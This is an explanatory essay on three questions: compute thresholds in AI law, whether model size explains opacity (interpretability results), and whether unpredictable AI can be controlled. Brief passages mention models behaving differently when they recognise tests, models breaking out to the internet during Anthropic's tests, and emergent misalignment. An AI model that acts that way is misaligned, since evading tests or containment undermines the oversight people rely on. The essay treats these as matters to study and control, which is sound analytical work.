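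*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the state thresholds could remain in force. The sponsors have described the models they want to cover without giving a number. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier models". Senator Adam Schiff's release on the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried on December 3, refers to "the most advanced" AI development. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, originally varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules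 for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

Terms such as "frontier" and "most advanced" describe what a rule is aiming at, but a company deciding whether to file a report needs a test it can apply. Whoever writes that test will face the same choice as the EU.

### A measure and a filter

Many countries invite women to breast cancer screening from about the age of 50. Doctors know that most of these women are healthy and that some younger women have breast cancer. Age is still a good basis for the invitation, because it is already on record and risk rises with age, but it would not justify giving someone chemotherapy.

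A law can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and this requires only that compute be an easy way to choose them. If crossing the threshold is enough to justify restrictions, the law depends on the stronger assumption that compute shows how dangerous a model is.

Most of the EU's extra duties suit the use of training compute as a filter, since they require a developer to find out what its model can do and deal with what it finds. The duty to secure the model applies whatever the tests show, but that precaution would make sense for any valuable model. The Act's term "model with systemic risk" is less careful than its design. It sounds like a finding, but for most models it means only that their training compute passed 10^25 floating-point operations and nobody rebutted the resulting presumption.

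### The case for the filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an "initial filter". They accept that it is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

One advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much a training run will take before it begins, because they have to budget for the chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations would take a thousand of these chips about a year. Nobody could do that by accident, and few small companies or university laboratories could do it at all.

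Each alternative to training compute has drawbacks. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, but it cannot change how much compute was used to train it. The number of users is unknown until after release. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because small companies such as DeepSeek have built very influential models. A size test could also catch a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have missed small companies with influential models, depending on how it defined size.

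A compute threshold also leaves regulators with a manageable number of models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had passed 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believed had not but could not rule out. Its database held over 3,700 models, though many were old. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and eight had no numerical estimate. The number above 10^25 must be higher by now. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

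Compute is harder to check from outside than its defenders suggest. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies that rent out chips could confirm how much a developer had used. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a trial of this method, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

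### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker's central claim is that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also objects that the thresholds ignore how people use a model after training, and doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

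Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that contain them. This answers part of the objection. A filter can tolerate exceptions, just as screening by age can tolerate healthy 60-year-olds. If some high-compute models are harmless, some testing will be unnecessary, and in the EU a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Unpredictable abilities are, if anything, a reason to examine the models most likely to have new ones.

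The reply is weaker against the claim that the relationship is unstable. A threshold written into law stays the same until lawmakers change it, so one that worked well when they chose it may, a few years later, miss a large share of the models they meant to cover.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, for example by using better training text or improving the network's design. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms improve performance as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. A 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

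If the halving time is h months, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of eight months, three years contain four and a half halvings, and 2^4.5 is about 23. A result that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would then take about 4 × 10^23. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Halving time | Compute needed three years later for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
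|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| 9 months | 6 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Both estimates rest on research done before developers began training models heavily in reasoning. The eight-month figure is also for predicting text, so the compute needed for a given ability in mathematics or programming may have fallen faster.

If the EU kept lowering its threshold to match, it would cover older models that are no longer advanced by current standards. A threshold of 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, would cover Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2022. The same amount of compute produces a much better model today than it did then, so no single figure corresponds to the same ability in models of different ages. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, as a closer proxy for risk, but regulators would find it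 much harder to measure.

Meanwhile, the leading models have used more and more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute behind the leading models has grown fivefold a year since then, as the earlier trend suggests, it was about 125 times higher three years later. A compute threshold that suited 2023 would then be about 20 times too high to catch every new model as able as the best of 2023, and more than 100 times too low to pick out only the leaders.

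Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the law is for. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which supports raising the threshold as those models improve. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari's April paper describes, recommend 10^26 with regular reviews. If the law were instead meant to cover any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, raising the threshold would exempt more of those models.

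The Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold but gives no formula for setting it. Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament's online timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. But Ansari's September 2026 survey still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

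### Compute that the rules do not count

Regular updates might be enough if the only change were that ordinary training became more efficient. In an article from 2025, which it wrote with contributors to a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that they probably won't be, because developers have also changed how they spend compute. (Google DeepMind builds models that these laws cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

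When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning added so little to the total. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train models in reasoning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Reasoning training can also add far more ability per unit of compute than pre-training does. R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 10% on a mathematics competition exam before reasoning training and 71% after it, though this training used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

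The model that R1-Zero started from uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding another fifth brings the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold and about 4% of California's. DeepSeek built R1 from the same starting model. R1 was on Bommasani and colleagues' list of notable frontier models in March 2025, but a compute test alone would have missed it.

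A count of training compute can easily miss other computation that contributes to a model's abilities. A model that learns from a larger one benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. Developers also train separate "reward models" to grade answers during training, and according to Epoch AI, the rules ignore the compute this takes. The EU counts compute used to generate artificial training text, but Biden's order did not. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. After release, a model may gain further abilities from tools such as a web browser, or from more computation when answering.

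Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models developed with the most compute. It suggests that regulators use compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, together with tests of what the models can do. Bommasani and colleagues likewise say that compute should not be used alone, and that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an initial filter.

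### Which criticisms defeat the filter

Critics object that compute is not the same as danger, that some large models are harmless, and that harm depends on how people use a model. These objections refute the claim that compute measures danger. They are much weaker against using compute as a filter for deciding which models need attention, because a filter only has to be easy to apply and to make models above the threshold more likely to need attention than those below it.

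Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small specialised models can be dangerous too, is stronger. A general-purpose threshold could easily miss a small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses. Lawmakers can address this by adding a second filter, as Biden's order did with a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A law with only one threshold and no other way to cover a model still has this weakness.

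Erosion and uncounted compute are the most damaging criticisms because they concern the models that a threshold misses. Because of them, a fixed threshold alone cannot reliably catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. A threshold can still be used to find the few most advanced models, as long as those tend to be the ones trained with the most compute and regulators can add models that fall below it. The EU can add them by designation, but a case like R1 shows that it would have to use that power, and fairly quickly. A law without that power would depend much more on setting the threshold at the right level.

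Rules stricter than a compute filter need a stronger justification. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute. Limiting compute restricts what a company may build before anyone has examined the result. Supporters might justify this as a way to slow progress while safety research catches up, but they would need evidence that growth in compute is driving the danger and that companies could not get round the limit with better methods.

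People sometimes infer that a model is dangerous because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, or safe because it fell below that threshold. The first inference is wrong as stated, but models above the threshold are more likely than most to have advanced abilities, which supports a request to test them. The second inference is weaker. Being below the threshold is weak evidence that a model was not among the most capable of 2023, and by 2026 many models below it could do more than the best models of 2023.

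## Are models opaque because they are big?

People also use size to explain why nobody understands AI models. The Axios column mentioned earlier attributed this to the number of variables behind each word. Gyges makes the same point about a poem written by a model in the popular explainer *Do we understand how neural networks work?*. Each word of the poem depends on every word of the request, the words before it, a small random factor and the exact values of millions or billions of parameters. Nobody can hold all of that in mind at once, which Gyges calls "a basic problem of scale".

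Size doesn't explain why a system is opaque. Engineers work with enormous programs every day, and some tiny networks have taken researchers a great deal of work to decode.

### Large programs that people understand

Like a large model, the Linux kernel is too big for anyone to hold in mind. It is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers, and it has tens of millions of lines of code. But an engineer who wants to know how it reads a file can find the code that does this and ignore nearly all the rest, because someone wrote that code for a purpose, gave its variables meaningful names and limited how other parts can affect it. Programmers do get lost in old code, but usually because of misleading names or unplanned interactions between parts, which short programs can have too.

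Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, draw a similar contrast in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason.

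### A small network that took great effort to read

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that could do only one kind of addition. It added numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 = 17, much as 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock. The network had one layer with 512 neurons, units that each compute a single number from their inputs. Judging by the sizes of its parts, it had about 227,000 parameters. GPT-3 has about 770,000 times as many.

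The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training sums it got nearly all of them right. By then anyone could read every parameter and check every answer, and still have no idea how the network did it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method:

1. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes.
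2. It combines the two positions using a rule from trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine. This gives the position of the sum on the circle.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if c is wrong.
4. It does all this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

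One circle would not be enough to clearly separate the right answer, which scores 1 on each circle, from every wrong one. When k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, and a full turn is 113. When k is 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

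The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's outputs. The error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five values of k, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. Their formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. The explanation is very good but incomplete, since 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely follow any single value of k. They report that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort".

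That effort does not automatically carry over to the next network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on the same kind of sum, with 59 numbers instead of 113. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both come to 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by checking which line is nearest to the midpoint. The lines divide the circle into slices, so the researchers call this method the Pizza.

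The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks make up for this by using several circles. One network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three. Small changes to a network's width, or to the strength of its attention (the part that moves information between words or numbers), could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks used even more complicated methods.

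*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of a single, more abstract method. So an explanation of one network may apply in outline to another, even if the details differ.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) examined simplified transformers in which each weight can take only two or three values. These networks learned methods similar to those of ordinary transformers and were no easier to interpret.

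### Why trained networks are hard to read

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its error, whether or not people can follow the result. Gyges gives this explanation as well as the one about scale, saying that training settled all the details and "no person did it". Colleagues would object if a programmer stored a customer's age and shoe size in the same number, but training will combine unrelated quantities like this whenever it reduces the error.

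The best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of values. Suppose a network has only two neurons and needs three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
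| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's current value by the concept's value for that neuron and adds the two results. If a picture shows only a cat, the test for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts, but a person who sees −0.5 on neuron 1 cannot tell whether it means a car or a cloud. If a cat and a car appear together, both tests give only 0.5, so this works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

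Researchers have tried to undo superposition with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, represent something a person can name. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

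In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for that early image network. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Earlier researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. In a version with a better design but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. If the interpretations hold up, this is strong evidence against blaming size, though Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

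Two studies from November 2026 point to the same conclusion for language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that people can concisely describe what neurons do and predict when they will be active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites the first study's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%.

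Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but its contribution is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

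Researchers may therefore have overestimated how tangled networks are. But even if every neuron has one clear function, no one chose that function, so researchers still have to discover it after training.

### Do larger models get harder to read?

Larger models give researchers more work. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, gives three reasons to expect difficulties above about 70 billion parameters. Components can combine across layers in more ways, each output depends on more components, and superposition may be worse, though the survey presents this last reason as a hypothesis.

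Direct tests don't show a simple relationship between size and opacity. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret parts of nine image networks, and found that neither network size nor the amount of training data made a difference. If anything, the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Attention in these models consists of many parallel units called heads. Each Pythia head has its own parameters, while groups of Qwen2.5 heads share some of theirs. Venkatesh removed heads from each model, starting with those that mattered most to a task, until it had lost 80% of its performance. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the mechanism was.

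| Model | Parameters | Heads removed: continuing a repeated pattern | Heads removed: recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | (could not do the task) | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 6 | 1 |

The differences between the families are much larger than those between sizes. The shared parameters may not be the cause, because the two families also had different training data and methods. Someone who finds the one head that a task depends on still has to work out what that head does. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for facts is in the first layer, where damage could disrupt much of the computation in later layers.

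Some developers now train models to be easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the company Guide Labs that pass much of each prediction through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Over a thousandfold range of training compute, the models with more compute identified concepts more accurately and relied on them more. An 8-billion-parameter version came within about 10% of the average test scores of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. By measures the company chose itself, these models became easier to understand as they grew, though the result applies only to models trained in this way.

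### Networks with most of their connections removed

In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same average error.

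For example, quoted text in the programming language Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model leave out a closing bracket. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Knowing a mechanism can therefore help people predict a failure they have not yet seen.

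When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. However, these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to build leading models this way. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

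Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many single weights have a simple explanation. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They counted a weight as explained only if the rule also held reliably on new text. By this test they explained 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Single weights may be the wrong thing to explain in an ordinary network, but the 0.4% was for a model with just 70 million parameters, so the result doesn't support the idea that a small model is transparent.

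### How far the field has come

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Neel Nanda, the lead researcher on the addition network, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted the claim was false.

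Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the field has achieved "not even one-thousandth" of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. They did not calculate this figure, but they stand by it. They also guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. They are describing the field in early 2025, before the work on sparse models and the recent results on neurons.

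Language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that the question strongly activated parts of a small Llama model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

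Amodei was much more hopeful in 2025, and bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Cammarata now claims that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

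These estimates are hard to compare because nobody has agreed on what to count. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed for this kind of study, reports that for 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour on a single prediction. The median circuit had only 12 neurons. Because each circuit covers just one prediction, we can infer little from these figures about the rest of what the model does.

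*Circuit Tracing* describes Anthropic's method for tracing computations in production models, in which researchers replace part of a model with a more readable approximation and study that instead. Goodfire researchers built such a replacement for *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Their best version reached 59% token accuracy, which they describe as consistent with Anthropic's results. The readable version would therefore often predict a different next word from the model it is meant to explain.

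Describing neurons one by one also leaves out how they work together, just as a list of every employee's duties would not explain why a company lost money. Someone could describe most of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain most of its answers, so Cammarata and Hilton may disagree less about the evidence than it appears from their numbers.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how networks work, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have behaved badly and someone has to find out why. Another is that the newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The tools have evidently become useful enough for investigating bad behaviour, but fewer people on the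 team are now working towards a full explanation of how networks work.

### Would smaller models be easier to understand?

Models are opaque because training sets their parameters without regard to whether people can follow them, and because researchers have so far worked out only a small part of what the parameters do. People who say that models are opaque because they have so many parameters give the wrong reason, but their conclusion still follows from the correct one, so this is a misstating error.

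The belief that size causes opacity does more damage when someone uses it to choose a solution, because building smaller models may not make them easier to read. The addition network was tiny and still took experts a lot of work to understand, and the 70-million-parameter model was the least readable of the four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested. If superposition is real, shrinking a network could even make it harder to read, because the same concepts would have to share fewer neurons.

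A small model usually has fewer abilities to explain, and there may be other good reasons to prefer one. But if the law requires a bank to give reasons for refusing a mortgage, replacing a large opaque model with a small opaque one will not provide those reasons. The bank would do better with a formula written by a person, or with a model trained to be readable, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

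It would also be a mistake to conclude that people can never understand the largest models. Much of the difficulty that size adds is extra work, and AI can now do some of it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for each weight, then checked the best one on text that the model had not seen. Whether such methods can keep up with new models is uncertain and will depend on how developers design and train those models, as well as on their size.

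## Does unpredictable mean uncontrollable?

The 2023 pause letter lists "understand", "predict" and "control" together, and many people assume that control depends on prediction. Some writers make predictability part of the definition of control. In a paper on whether people could contain AI systems far more capable than themselves, Haider defines complete control as "full predictability of AI actions and total adherence to safety requirements" and concludes that it is unattainable. That is probably true, but it does not settle whether people can have enough control to be safe.

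People control many things they cannot predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. A teacher cannot foresee what 30 children will do in a lesson but usually keeps order. Anyone who argues that AI is uncontrollable because it is unpredictable therefore needs a further reason. Some writers point out that AI may become more intelligent than the people trying to control it, and others appeal to mathematical limits on what computers can work out.

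### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's results

IBM's engineers knew what every number in Deep Blue meant. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they could also have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its behaviour. But they could not predict which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, because if they could, they could have beaten him themselves.

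Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a general principle in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The principle is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first person with amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

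The principle does not apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play. A reader of the entry also pointed out that someone could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took one second over each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. In practice, nobody could have predicted the moves without a machine much like Deep Blue.

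Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that as an opponent gets stronger, we become less sure of its moves but more sure of the result. Chess ratings show how sure we can be of the result. A player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If d is 100, the expected score is 0.64, so either player could easily win. Now suppose a club player with a rating of 1,500 meets a world champion with a rating of 2,850. The gap is 1,350 points and the champion's expected score is about 0.9996. In 10,000 games the club player could expect to collect about four points. The formula is less reliable for such unequal players, who rarely meet, but nobody would bet on the club player. Yet the club player cannot name the champion's next move, except when it is obvious, such as taking back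 a piece.

A strong player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from random ones. Yudkowsky compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary one, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but your forecast of the game is different. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move is probably better than you realized.

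We can be confident of the result only if we know the program's goal. Suppose an engineer had reversed a sign in Deep Blue so that it chose the positions it used to avoid. Nobody could have predicted all its moves then either, but it would have lost nearly every game. So we can sometimes predict a system's outcome without predicting its actions, and whether that outcome is good depends on the system's goal.

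This shows that "it will end badly" doesn't follow from "we can't tell what it will do". But it isn't reassuring if a very capable system has a goal that conflicts with ours, because then we can predict the bad outcome without knowing how the system will bring it about. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue is in roughly that position, since they can expect to lose even though they can't predict its moves.

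Deep Blue's engineers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of language models try to instil goals through training, and the experiments on emergent misalignment described earlier show that training can produce dispositions nobody intended. So these developers have less reason than IBM had to be confident about outcomes. People can sometimes predict a system's methods without knowing its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who found a well-made alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried power without knowing what the power was for.

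### Limiting losses without forecasting each one

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and neither the casino nor the gambler can tell where the ball will land. A gambler who puts €10 on red has a 19 in 37 chance of losing it, but cannot lose more than €10 on that spin. On average, the casino keeps 1/37 of each €10 bet, or about 27 cents. From a million such bets it can expect about €270,000, with a 95% chance that the total falls between about €250,000 and €290,000. It also sets a maximum stake so that one lucky spin cannot ruin it.

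Someone who borrows a share and sells it for €50, hoping to buy it back for less, loses €450 if the price rises to €500. Share prices are no harder to predict than roulette, but the possible loss here has no cap because the price can rise without limit. Control of this kind requires limits on what can go wrong, but not a forecast of each event.

The same approach works for some uses of AI. A shop could let a chatbot pay refunds of up to €20 each and €1,000 a day in total, and have its payment software enforce both limits. The shop would not know which customers would get a refund, or whether they deserved one, but it could not lose more than €1,000 a day in refunds. It could still lose money in other ways, for example if the chatbot gave out customers' addresses, and someone has to think of each way and limit it separately.

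An unpredictable system is harder to control when it may find ways round the limits placed on it. A roulette wheel cannot take more than the gambler has bet. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a chess program is limited too, since a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it will not knock the board over. An AI agent with internet access has far more options, and some may not occur to anyone. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to showing the blueprint of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century, who might not recognise it as a way to cool a house. With a system that far ahead of us, we may be unable to set a low upper bound on what it could achieve.

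The break-ins during Anthropic's tests, described earlier, had a much simpler cause. Checking whether the models could reach the internet would have prevented them, even with no better forecast of what the models would do.

### Erratic errors and wrong goals

A system can fail by behaving erratically or by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, and people need different precautions against each. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes to AI models' errors. They used a standard formula from statistics:

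error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose three kitchen scales weigh the same 100-gram weight many times:

| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
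| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The researchers call the share in the last column error-incoherence. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

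The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were still more erratic, though about equally accurate.

Model size had no consistent effect on how erratic the models were. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions and, if anything, more erratic on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means that their aim at the lowest point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

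In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues take this as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. But when developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue that goal more accurately.

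RobertM sharply criticized the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly for using "incoherence" in a sense quite different from its ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong. RobertM also thought that most of the experiments showed incoherence staying the same or falling as models grew.

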